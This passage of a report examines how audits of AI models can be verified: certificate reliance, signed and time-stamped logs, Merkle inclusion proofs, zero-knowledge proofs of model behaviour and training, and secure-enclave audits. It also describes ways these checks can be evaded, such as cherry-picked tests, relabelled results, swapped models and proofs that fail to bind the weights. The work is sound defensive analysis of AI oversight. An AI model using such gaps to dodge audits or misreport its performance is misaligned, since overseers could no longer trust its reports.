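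Counting certificates can mislead readers. Suppose the insurer rents its claims model from a vendor that holds an ISO 42001 certificate. A compliance platform marks "supplier governance" as passed because of that certificate. A SOC 2 auditor reads the platform's output and issues a clean report, which the hospital group's purchasing department files under "AI risk: assessed". A reader now has four documents that seem to show the model is sound, but only the ISO auditor examined the vendor. That audit covered the vendor's management system, and nobody measured how often the model is wrong.

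Each step also drops some detail. The vendor's certificate may cover only its Dublin office, while a team in Austin built the claims model. The certificate states its scope, but a platform that records only "ISO 42001: yes" omits the scope.

In the earlier example of 100 insurers, every good model and a fifth of the bad ones passed the audit, and 92% of certified insurers were within the limit. If two more auditors run their own tests, and all three auditors' mistakes are independent, a bad model passes all three audits only 0.8% of the time, and the share of certified insurers within the limit rises above 99%. If the second and third auditors only read the first certificate, the share stays at 92%, even though the hospital group sees three certificates in both cases.

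Several laws encourage this kind of reuse. California tells its agency to let companies use reports from similar audits where practicable, to spare them duplicate work. AB 1405 treats a licensed accountant who follows the profession's standards as meeting most of its requirements for reports and independence. Under the AI Act, a system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements, and an organisation applying to become a notified body can use its approvals under other laws to speed up the process. Each rule saves time and money, and none is unreasonable by itself. But later reviewers can pass on errors in earlier work because the rules allow them to rely on it without checking it again.

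The statement of limitations in AB 1405 could break the chain of reliance between audits by showing whether the first auditor ever ran the model. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company under audit, which doesn't have to pass it on. To see the full report and any report it relies on, the hospital group would have to make receiving them a condition of renewing the contract.

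## What do signatures, hashes and logs prove about audit records?

If the hospital group requires the full audit report before renewing the contract, the insurer can send a file with the figure 4%. The group can't tell whether the insurer wrote it after the test in March or last night, after reading the contract. A metadata auditor has the same problem with every record it receives. The simplest cryptographic remedy is to make the records tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect later changes.

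### From a file to a public log

The insurer would go through four steps on the day of the test.

1. It computes a hash of the whole test record. If the record is short, it first adds a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could hash the same record with every figure from 0% to 100% and see which one matches.
2. It signs the hash with its private key.
3. It sends a hash of the signed record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
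4. It submits the signed hash and the token to a log that anyone can read and that the log's operator may only add to.

The third step follows an Internet standard, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which requires the authority to use a trustworthy source of time and forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. The authority therefore vouches only for the time. If a thief steals the insurer's key in May, the token still shows that the insurer's March signature came before the theft.

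A token proves that a file existed before a certain moment, so the insurer can't write a file in June and claim it dates from March. But it can write ten files in March, each with a different figure, get a token for each, and later show whichever suits it. The authority wouldn't notice because it sees only hashes, and people reading the tokens wouldn't either, because the tokens don't name the customer.

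A log helps only if its operator can't quietly change it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe a log with this property. They designed it for web certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website, but they note that it would work for any kind of data. The log arranges its records in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. With eight records, A to H, the tree looks like this:

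```
                 root
             /          \
         ABCD            EFGH
        /    \          /    \
      AB      CD      EF      GH
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

The operator hashes each record, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of those, until a single hash remains. This is the root, which the operator signs and publishes. A change to any record changes the root.

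Suppose the insurer's test record is C. An auditor with a copy of C can compute its hash and needs only three more from the log: D, AB and EFGH. Combining C with D gives CD, combining AB with CD gives ABCD, and combining ABCD with EFGH gives the root. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. Laurie and colleagues call the three hashes an inclusion proof.

With 1,024 records the proof needs ten hashes, because each one the auditor combines with its own hash doubles the number of records covered, starting from one. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other 1,023 records. With a common hash function that has 32-byte outputs, the proof takes up 320 bytes. A log twice the size needs one more hash, and a log of a billion records needs thirty.

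To pass off a missing record as logged, the insurer would have to find ten hashes that lead from that record to the published root, which nobody can do in practice if the hash function is sound. The log also puts different markers in front of records and pairs of hashes, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as a record.

The tree also lets anyone check that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor kept the root from March, when the log had 1,024 records, and the log has 1,500 in June. The operator sends a single hash that covers the 476 newer records. If combining it with the March root gives the June root, the first 1,024 records are unchanged. Most log sizes require a few more hashes, but a log of 1,500 records never requires more than twelve.

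### Integrity, authorship, time, completeness and truth

People often describe a signed and logged record as "verified", but that word could refer to any of five properties.

| Property | The insurer's record | Does the method show it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is this the file that the insurer hashed in March? | Yes | A sound hash function, applied to the whole file |
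| Authorship | Did the insurer approve this file? | Yes | Nobody else having the insurer's key |
| Time | Did the file exist by 3 March? | Yes | An honest time-stamping authority or log |
| Completeness | Did the insurer enter every test it ran? | No | Evidence from outside the log |
| Truth | Did the test really give 4%? | No | Someone checking the test |

Even the first three can fail through careless design. In AI Trust OS, for instance, the hashes don't cover the date and findings of each check, so someone could still change those even if the hashes were logged.

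A signature is weaker evidence of who produced a record when software signs automatically. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give an example from photography. Some cameras sign each photo as they take it. A cropped photo no longer matches that signature, so the editing software signs the new version. Anyone who compromises the editing software could sign any image. Similarly, if the insurer's test program signs its own results, an employee who can alter the program can make it sign any error rate.

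### A logged 4% when the test gave 19%

Suppose the insurer tested 1,000 claims in March and the model got 190 of them wrong, an error rate of 19%, but an employee recorded 4%. The insurer then hashed the record, signed it, obtained a token and entered it in the log.

In June the metadata auditor confirms that the hash matches the file, the signature is the insurer's, the token is from 3 March, and the ten hashes lead to the published root. The model still gets almost one claim in five wrong. The checks don't reveal this because they compare the record with its earlier state, and the record was already false when the insurer hashed it.

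The log does stop the insurer from swapping the file for a better one or denying that it made the claim if disputed bills later suggest that the true rate is near 19%. In the earlier example, lying was worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure was below 20%. If the insurer could avoid the consequences of half of all exposures by blaming a draft or a missing file, that threshold would rise to 40%. A log that rules out those excuses brings it back to 20%, but doesn't make exposure more likely.

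The insurer could also commit to the 1,000 individual results instead of just the summary. It would build a Merkle tree with one entry per claim and publish the root. Each entry would contain the claim, the model's decision and whether the decision was right. The auditor would then pick entries at random, and the insurer would reveal only those, each with an inclusion proof of at most ten hashes. The other patients' records would stay private as long as the insurer had added a random number to each entry before hashing it.

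To get from 19% to 4%, somebody must have relabelled 150 of the 190 errors as correct, which is 15% of the file. An auditor who draws 20 entries has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the relabelled ones. Checking 20 entries takes about five hours at fifteen minutes each, and the auditor can do it without the model by comparing each claim and decision with the policy's terms. Because of the commitment, the insurer can't correct the entries after it learns which ones the auditor has picked.

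An auditor who works this way can catch false labels but not decisions that someone changed in the file. If the employee had changed the model's refusals to approvals, each entry would look like a correct decision. To detect the change, the auditor would need to run the model or receive a proof that the model produced the recorded decisions.

### Records that never entered the log

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but no proof shows that the log holds every record it should. If the insurer tests its model ten times and enters only the best result, the log will record that result accurately and unalterably but omit the other nine.

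Web certificates avoid much of this problem. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. A criminal who forged a certificate for a bank's website would then have to log it before browsers would accept it, and the bank could find it by searching the log for certificates it didn't ask for.

With test results, the incentive is the opposite. The hospital group could refuse any result that isn't in the log, and the insurer would log the one it wanted to show. But it could still mislead the hospital group by leaving out the nine bad results, and would lose nothing by doing so. There is also no equivalent of the bank, because nobody outside the insurer knows how many tests there should be.

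Numbering runs consecutively can reveal some omitted runs. The insurer's test software gives each run the next number and logs it before the run starts. If the log contains runs 1 to 6 and run 8, the auditor asks about run 7. This assumes that nobody can test the model without the software. It also misses runs left off the end of the list, unless an outsider knows the latest number. Gaps in the serial numbers on time-stamp tokens don't reveal missing runs, because Adams and colleagues require those numbers to be unique but not consecutive, and an authority may serve many customers.

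Counter-signatures give evidence to a party whose interests differ from the insurer's. Each time the insurer decides a bill, it could log the decision and send the hospital group a signed receipt. If the group has receipts for 60 refusals that aren't in the log, the insurer has left them out. This works only if the group keeps its receipts and is willing to complain. It doesn't cover the insurer's private tests, because nobody outside the insurer receives anything when it runs one. To cover tests too, an outsider would have to hold the test claims and release each batch only after the insurer has logged a request for it.

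Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator could defeat their checks by showing different trees to different readers, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. For example, the operator could show the auditor a tree that includes a failed test and the hospital group a tree without it, and both trees would pass every check. Readers can guard against this by accepting only a root that several independent witnesses have all signed, each after confirming that the log has only grown. This works as long as at least one witness is honest. Witnesses can't detect a test that the insurer never entered.

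The most promising remedy may be to log the plan for a test before running it. Balan and colleagues note that a commitment lets someone show that they fixed a statement before an event. In February the insurer could log a plan to test version 3.1 on 3 March on 200 claims, and let an outsider draw the claims at random on the day. It could still run private tests, but it couldn't substitute their results for the announced one. For the model with a true error rate of 6% in the earlier example, this cuts the chance of a misleading 4% result from about 80% to about 15%. If the insurer dislikes the result and files nothing, the auditor will see a plan without a result. The hospital group still has to insist on a plan and reject an insurer that files a new one every week.

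### An honest auditor with the wrong files

So far the auditor has been checking the insurer's test records. The auditor has a different problem when something goes wrong in use and they have to reconstruct what happened.

Suppose the insurer's model refuses a patient's claim for surgery in April. In September an auditor asks for the model that made the decision, and the insurer hands over version 3.2, which is more lenient than the version it ran in April. The insurer may be cheating, or its staff may have lost track of which version it used. The auditor runs the patient's claim, the model approves it, and the auditor honestly reports that it found no fault.

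In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) study systems in which several parties train or use a model together without sharing their data, such as banks that want a joint model of credit risk. Any party may alter its data or model, by accident or on purpose, before handing it to the auditor. The auditor would have to watch all of the training and use to rule this out, which is rarely practical. Lycklama and colleagues therefore argue that "even a trusted auditor is not sufficient". Their system, Arc, has the parties commit to their inputs when they train or use the model.

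During training, each data owner commits to its dataset. The computers that train the model check the data against those commitments, then commit to the finished model and to the random numbers that training used. The model's owner keeps a receipt with all the commitments and signatures.

A customer who uses the model identifies it by its commitment, and the computers stop if the owner supplies a different model. The computers commit to the customer's input and the model's answer, and the owner signs. The customer gets a longer receipt that covers both the training and this answer.

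When an audit takes place, possibly years later, the customer presents the receipt and everyone submits their inputs again. The system compares each input with its commitment. If one doesn't match, the system stops and identifies who is at fault. Otherwise it runs the audit without revealing the data or the model to the auditor. Checking ordinary hashes in this kind of joint secret computation would be very slow, so Lycklama and colleagues designed a substitute that they found to be orders of magnitude faster.

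With such a receipt from April, the patient could show that version 3.2 is the wrong model. The insurer can't produce a convincing commitment later, because one made in September shows only what the insurer had in September.

The system assumes that at least one party that supplies or receives something is honest. The insurer owns the data, the model and the computers, so here the honest party would have to be the patient or the hospital group, who would need to ask for receipts before any dispute began. When one company does all the training and decision-making on its own machines, its signature isn't enough to show that it did the computation correctly, so Arc also requires a cryptographic proof of the computation. The commitments don't show that the training data were any good. If the insurer trained the model on ten years of wrong refusals, the audit would still confirm that it used the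 data it committed to.

### Who offers this today

Companies already sell the basic service. *Prove what you can't share*, a page from a vendor that stores hashes on the Arweave network, describes a version in which the customer hashes and signs a file on its own premises and the vendor permanently records the hash. The page says these proofs show "integrity and existence, not arbitrary statements", and that they don't show that data are correct or unbiased or that a model's output is right. It also acknowledges that a customer can't fingerprint the internals of a closed model that runs on somebody else's servers. An insurer that rents its claims model could therefore log what it sent and what came back, but not which model produced the output.

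Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet built a system that verifies every stage from the training data to the final answer.

A signature is much stronger evidence if the signer measured the figure itself. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, used to do this through a service called Evaluation on the Hub, which could test more than 75,000 models on 11,000 datasets, according to *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (2022). In *Announcing Evaluation on the Hub*, the company explained that self-reported results might suffer from bugs, differences in implementation, "or worse". It ran the tests on servers it controlled and signed the scores. Marino and colleagues suggested this approach for checking metadata about models that outsiders can't open.

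Hugging Face has since archived that service, but its successor also supports signed results. The new system, in beta since February, collects scores from individual models' pages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Anyone can propose a score, and the system records who changed what and when. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which still labels the feature a work in progress, a "verified" badge means the score has a valid token showing that the test ran on the company's own job service. The token is optional, so signed and unsigned scores can appear on the same leaderboard.

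This arrangement provides good evidence that the reported result is true, at least for the test in question, because an outsider ran the test. It provides weaker evidence that the results are complete, because a model's author can test privately first, and InfoQ notes that authors can close other people's proposals and hide results for their own models.

It also requires access to the model, because Hugging Face's service has to run the model. An insurer might still prefer it to giving every customer's auditor access, since one host would test the model once and any number of hospital groups could check the signature.

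Readers need to know what a badge covers before they rely on it. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a checkmark for test results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account, to show that the numbers come "straight from the source". The insurer's 4% would count as verified there because the insurer had supplied it.

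## Can a company prove facts about a model without revealing it?

An employee could rewrite refusals as approvals in the insurer's test file, so an auditor who can't run the model needs proof that it produced the recorded decisions. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this. The company runs the model on its own machines and publishes a file that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

### The statement, the witness and the guarantees

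Such a proof has a public part, the statement, and a hidden part, the witness. In the insurer's case, the statement might consist of:

- a commitment to the model's weights
- the model's architecture
- 1,000 test claims, with the correct decision for each
- the claimed result, which is 40 wrong decisions

The witness consists of the weights and every intermediate number the model computes to reach its decisions. The insurer asserts that it has weights that match the commitment and produce exactly 40 errors on those claims.

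Completeness means that an insurer whose assertion is true and that follows the procedure will pass the check. Soundness means that an insurer whose assertion is false has a negligible chance of passing, even if it cheats, for example by substituting other weights or reporting 40 errors when the model made 190. Zero knowledge, or secrecy, means that the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the assertion is true.

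Most of these proofs are also short and quick to check, so the hospital group could check one itself, whereas readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic had no such proof to check.

Even if the model stays secret, the auditor still learns its answers. If the auditor asks for a separate proof about each of 1,000 claims, it learns 1,000 decisions, and a fraudster could study those just as well as ordinary query results. The insurer therefore has a reason to limit the questions it will answer.

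### Checking a sum without adding it up

A proof can let someone check a long computation without repeating it. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so most of the proof consists of claims that a long list of numbers has a certain total. A verifier can check such a total with very little work by using the sumcheck protocol. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), most publicly available provers that can handle large language models use this protocol.

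Suppose the list has only four numbers, and the insurer claims that they add up to 10.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 |

The formula 3 − x − 2y + 4xy gives the right number for each cell in the table. It also gives values for points outside the table, such as x = 5 and y = 3, and the protocol depends on these extra values.

1. The insurer sends a formula for the row totals, 4 + 2x. The auditor checks that the two real rows, 4 and 6, add up to 10.
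2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5. The total of that imaginary row should be 14.
3. The insurer sends a formula for the cells in that row, −2 + 18y. The auditor checks that the cells at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −2 and 16, add up to 14.
4. The auditor picks a random y, say 3, where the insurer's formula gives 52. The insurer must now open its commitment at that single cell and show that the committed numbers also give 52.

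If the insurer had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3x instead of the true 4 + 2x. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so unless the auditor happens to pick that point, the insurer has to defend another false total in the next round, and opening the commitment at the end exposes the false claim. Real systems pick from about 2^255 numbers, so the auditor is very unlikely to pick that point. Each round halves the list, so a billion terms take about thirty rounds.

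This simple version reveals to the auditor that the rows add up to 4 and 6. Zero-knowledge versions hide such details by adding random numbers to the formulas and commitments.

To cover a whole network, the prover starts from the final decision and works backwards. A claim about one layer's output becomes a claim about its weights and another about its input, which is the previous layer's output. For steps that aren't simple sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

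### Why neural networks cost so much to prove

Checking is cheap, but producing the proof can take thousands of times as long as running the model. Xia and colleagues give four reasons.

AI chips are fast because they use imprecise numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Many proof systems instead use whole numbers of about 256 bits that wrap around at a large prime, and this arithmetic has no fractions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model scores two answers ½ and 1 and has to turn those scores into shares of ⅓ and ⅔. If the prover stores the scores as 500 and 1,000 and divides each by their total of 1,500, rounding leaves shares of 0 and 1, so the prover has to scale the scores up again before dividing. When the same researchers rounded down instead of to the nearest whole number, one image classifier's accuracy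 fell by 11 percentage points.

The witness is also far larger than the model. For one step of fine-tuning (further training) on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and can run on an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling one layer at a time. The prover must commit to all this data and move whatever doesn't fit in the chip's memory on and off the chip. Committing to one block of about 1.1 gigabytes and producing the accompanying proof took 463 seconds on a fast server processor.

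### ZkAudit: prove the training, then answer the question

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, which lets a company prove facts about its training data as well as its model. In the first stage, the company proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset.

1. The company commits to each training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples. A company that chose the order could make the model misbehave on certain inputs without anyone detecting it.
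3. The company trains the model and proves each step, including the corrections to the weights.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, an auditor asks a question in the form of a function of the data and weights. The company computes the answer and publishes it with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

A photographer might suspect that a company trained an image classifier on her picture. The auditor's function turns each training image into a list of numbers describing its content and compares that list with the one for her picture. The company can then prove that none of its images is similar to hers without showing her the images. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on 1,020 flower photographs for $108, about ten cents an image. The $108 almost certainly doesn't include the proof of training, because the cheapest one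 that kept accuracy within one percentage point of normal cost $282.

The models were small. The largest image classifier had about 3.5 million weights, and proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on how precise the arithmetic was. Checking the proof took ten milliseconds. For another model, which recommended films, the company could show where a particular film ranked by proving the model's scores for a random sample of films. This cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within five percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within one point, because five times the precision takes about 25 times the sample. An audit that required training the model twice cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that a large listed company pays on average for its financial audit, but their model covered only 6,040 users and 3,706 films.

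ZkAudit hides the weights but not the architecture. A rival could see how many layers the insurer's model has and how they connect, which Cen and Alur say a company might want to keep secret.

### How much trust ZkAudit removes

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues claim that ZkAudit works without third parties and "without any assumptions of trust". The first claim is largely right, because the company no longer has to find an outsider whom both sides trust to see its data and weights. The researchers consider finding such an outsider the main practical obstacle to audits.

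The second half goes too far, even for the cryptography. The version they tested relies on public parameters derived from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. More than 75 participants generated the parameters together, and the secret is safe if at least one of them was honest. This is a weak assumption, but it is an assumption. (Another version needs no secret, at the price of longer proofs.)

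The more serious assumptions concern the data. According to its paper, ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned training data. An appendix adds that a complete audit also needs evidence that the data are valid and that the company processed them correctly before training. Like Arc, ZkAudit would accept an insurer's wrongful refusals as training data.

The copyright example has another gap, because ZkAudit lets a company start from a public model that somebody else trained, as the researchers did in their image experiments. The proof then covers only the later training. If the original developer had used the photographer's picture, the company could still truthfully prove that its own 1,020 images didn't include it. The photographer also has to accept the function's measure of similarity, which might miss a cropped copy.

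### ZKMLOps: where a proof fits in an audit

The ZkAudit paper presents its examples as proofs of concept. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examines how an auditor might use proofs in practice. Its framework, ZKMLOps, runs existing proof software in a fixed order and checks that each step has produced the files the next one needs.

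In their main example, a bank has to show an auditing firm that its credit scores come from the model the bank declared.

1. During setup, the bank converts the model into a form the proof software can handle and hashes the result together with the weights. This hash becomes part of the public statement of every later proof, so a proof made with a different version won't match.
2. During key exchange, the bank sends the auditor the key needed to check its proofs.
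3. The bank runs the model on an input from an approved set and produces a proof that the score is correct.
4. The auditor verifies the proof.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed such proofs on a desktop computer. For a network with 7,800 weights, trained on credit data, each proof took about 0.74 seconds to generate and 0.15 seconds to check. Running the model without a proof takes about seven millionths of a second, so generating the proof takes roughly 100,000 times as long. Even so, if the insurer used a model this small, it could prove all 10,000 decisions it makes in a month in about two hours.

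They also generated proofs for decisions by five image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, and each proof took just under eight seconds. The time didn't grow with model size because the software padded all five models to the same size. They ran each model only once, and the results give little indication of how long a proof would take for a model too large to fit that size.

A busier company could prove a random sample of its decisions. If the insurer proved one decision in a thousand, proving would take far less computation, but the sample could easily miss a switch to another model. For example, if it used a different model for 200 of its 10,000 claims, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

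Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proofs shift trust rather than eliminate it, because the auditor no longer relies on the company's honesty but still relies on the cryptography and on the link between the proof and the files. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor also has to find out where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires, and whether the bank's live service runs the committed model. An automated platform that recorded "proof verified: passed" would skip these three checks.

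### zkLLMPoT: prove the result instead of the training

Proving every training step is infeasible for a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) instead proves how the finished model performs on an auditor's test.

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and the range of results it will accept.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts only now, so that the company can't tune the model to them.
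4. The company runs the model on the texts and sends the result, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result falls in the range.

The length of the training run doesn't affect the resources required. The paper calculates that a cheating company would succeed about once in 2^127 attempts, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold.

The default measure is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The hospital group cares about wrong decisions, so its auditor would have to define a different measure, which the protocol allows. But an auditor can't use the protocol to answer the photographer's question, because the proof doesn't involve the training data. At best, an unusually low loss on a particular text suggests that the model was trained on it.

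The headline figure is 131 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, on one data-centre chip, with a check that takes under half a second. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving took 41 to 59 seconds. These numbers need several qualifications:

- They are sums of separate timings for the main operations in the model, some of them interpolated from measurements at other sizes. Liang and colleagues report no timing of one complete proof.
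- The inputs were made-up numbers with the dimensions of real models, not the weights of a trained one.
- Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour at 13 billion. The company pays this once per model.
- The test was a single text of 512 tokens, which is perhaps a page.

If the figures hold up, generating the proofs for the insurer's audit would take less time than the human work. At 131 seconds each, one chip would need about 98 hours to generate proofs for 2,700 one-page claims, while people would need 675 hours to work out the correct decisions. However, real claims with medical histories attached are longer than a page.

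Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure. If the auditor secretly gave the insurer the test claims before step 2, the proof would still be valid, so the hospital group has to trust the auditor not to do this, even if it checks the proof itself.

### Proof costs in November 2026

Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers of recent systems reported. The table adds ZkAudit and ZKMLOps for comparison. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so only large differences in cost mean much.

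| System | Content of the proof | Weights in the model | Reported proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | One credit decision | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds |
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 47 to 328 seconds |
| DeepProve | Text that the model generated | 270 million | One minute for 86 tokens |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
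| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, main operations only |

One entry in their review, if true, would put most of this table out of date. A company called Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, on a single chip. That is dozens of times faster than DeepProve, on a model more than a hundred times larger, but the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

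Xia and colleagues also ran several of the systems themselves. Running zkLLM's public code on a whole model with 7 billion weights would have taken about 25 minutes, nearly twice the time its developers reported for a model with 13 billion. The two tests used different versions and chips, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to treat published timings with caution.

No single operation takes up most of the proving time in every system. In VeriLoRA, the part of the proof concerning the model's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input was 64 or 2,048 tokens long, while the corresponding part for intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. A proof can also fail because it needs too much memory. The longest fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte chip but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. An insurer whose model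 reads long files would run into the same limits.

Speeding up one operation may help less than it seems. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the time to prove one layer fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0 because some changes cancelled out others.

### Verifying the training of frontier models

None of these systems comes close to proving how a company trained a frontier model. Governments would like to know, partly because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations, and developers report their own operation counts. By an earlier estimate, proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to avoid that expense in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

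Under one proposal, the company would prove only a sample of training steps, chosen at random by the auditor. Before training, it would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training specification. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. The company would then repeat the computation for each chosen step and prove that its declared procedure produces both the published hashes and the recorded traffic. The architecture would stay secret, unlike in ZkAudit, and the proof would cover the chips' actual arithmetic instead of a whole-number approximation.

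The paper estimates that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which they normally don't. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The paper puts a working proof of concept about three years away and lists thirteen open problems. The plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Many leading models now depend on both, so the first version would miss much of what frontier developers do.

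The traffic recorder provides independent evidence that the training run took place. Without such evidence, the paper acknowledges, a company could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. So even this plan, which relies on cryptography as far as it can, requires an outsider to install equipment in the company's data centre.

### What remains on trust after a proof verifies

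Suppose the insurer proves that its committed model made 40 errors on 1,000 claims, and the hospital group verifies the proof. The group still has to trust that the proved statement is the one it cares about, that the claims and labels are genuine, and that the insurer doesn't use another model.

A proof covers only the relation its designers specified, which may be narrower than it sounds. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's architecture and number of weights but sets the weights so that most of the computation does nothing. The proof that the provider ran the model correctly still verifies, although the model is in effect much smaller than advertised. An insurer that rented a large model for its accuracy could get the equivalent of a small one, with a valid proof for every decision. Testing the committed model on insurance claims, as zkLLMPoT would, protects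 the insurer better because it measures accuracy.

The software may also fail to check what its designers intended. Xia and colleagues tested a version of zkLLM and found that they could change the model's weights and the proof would still verify, because the code didn't tie the weights to the statement being proved. The hospital group can't find such a flaw by running the check, so an expert has to read the code. Proofs also usually cover a rounded copy of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues report rounding errors of up to one part in a thousand, which could change a decision that was nearly a tie. The auditor should ask how many claims are that close.

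The labels are the weakest point in the insurer's case. Suppose again that the model got 190 of the 1,000 claims wrong and an employee relabelled 150 of those errors as correct. The insurer could then produce a valid proof that the model's decisions differ from the labels in only 40 cases. The proof rules out altered decisions, and an auditor who compares 20 randomly chosen entries with the policy's terms has about a 96% chance of finding a false label. Neither check rules out invented claims or a set of easy claims that the insurer picked. The hospital group could supply some of its own past bills, since it knows those are real.

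A proof about one model doesn't show that the insurer uses that model for every claim. The insurer can prove facts about version 3.1 while using version 3.2 to decide claims, or send expensive claims to a harsher model that it never committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues call the first problem the deployment integrity gap, and suggest closing it with evidence about the live service, for instance from secure hardware. The insurer could also attach a proof to every decision it sends the hospital group. For a model with 13 billion weights, proofs for 10,000 one-page claims a month would keep one chip busy for about fifteen days at zkLLMPoT's estimated speed, so this is no longer unrealistic.

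The hospital group should then compare the input in each proof with the file it sent. If the insurer's scanner reads only the first ten pages, the insurer can produce a valid proof that the committed model refused a claim, even though the model never received the surgeon's letter on page eleven.

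## Can an audit run inside secure hardware replace access by people?

To produce a zero-knowledge proof about the auditor's test, the insurer has to run the test claims on its own machines, so it gets a copy of them. A secure enclave can keep each side's secrets from the other. The insurer loads its model, the auditor loads the claims and the correct decisions, and a program that both have approved counts the errors.

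The auditor could then use the same claims again next year instead of paying people to decide new ones. If the insurer had a copy, it could train its model on the answers, and a second test with those claims would prove little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current outside evaluation methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

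### What the chip measures and signs

Outsiders need to know what the enclave is running. They learn this through remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip saying which code is running in its enclave. During manufacture, the chip maker burns in secret numbers from which the chip derives a private key. The maker then publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the rest of the process. In the insurer's case it would go like this:

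1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the software that both sides have agreed on, from the operating system up to the testing program.
2. Before each layer of software starts, the layer below computes its hash. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
4. The insurer and the auditor each send the enclave a random number. The chip answers each with a signed report containing the measurements, the enclave's public key and that number.
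5. Each side checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurements match the agreed software, and that the report contains its own random number, which rules out an old report.
6. Only then do they send their files, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result.

During the test, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read the weights or the claims.

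A measurement tells the auditor little unless someone knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code of almost every layer and to make sure that anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical result. The hospital group doesn't have to rebuild the software itself, because one honest person who rebuilds the agreed version and publishes the mismatch is enough to expose an operator who has substituted other software.

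The agreed software can also be unsafe. If it allows remote log-in, an administrator could change the testing program after the chip has signed its report, and the measurements would still look right. Enclave software therefore usually leaves out remote log-in and restricts outgoing messages.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full audit around this mechanism. It has three steps.

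- **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the company loads it into a preparatory enclave that rounds the weights to make it smaller. The chip signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded copy.
- **Audit.** The company loads the model, and the auditor loads the test code and data. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the result, and publishes the score in a public log with the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
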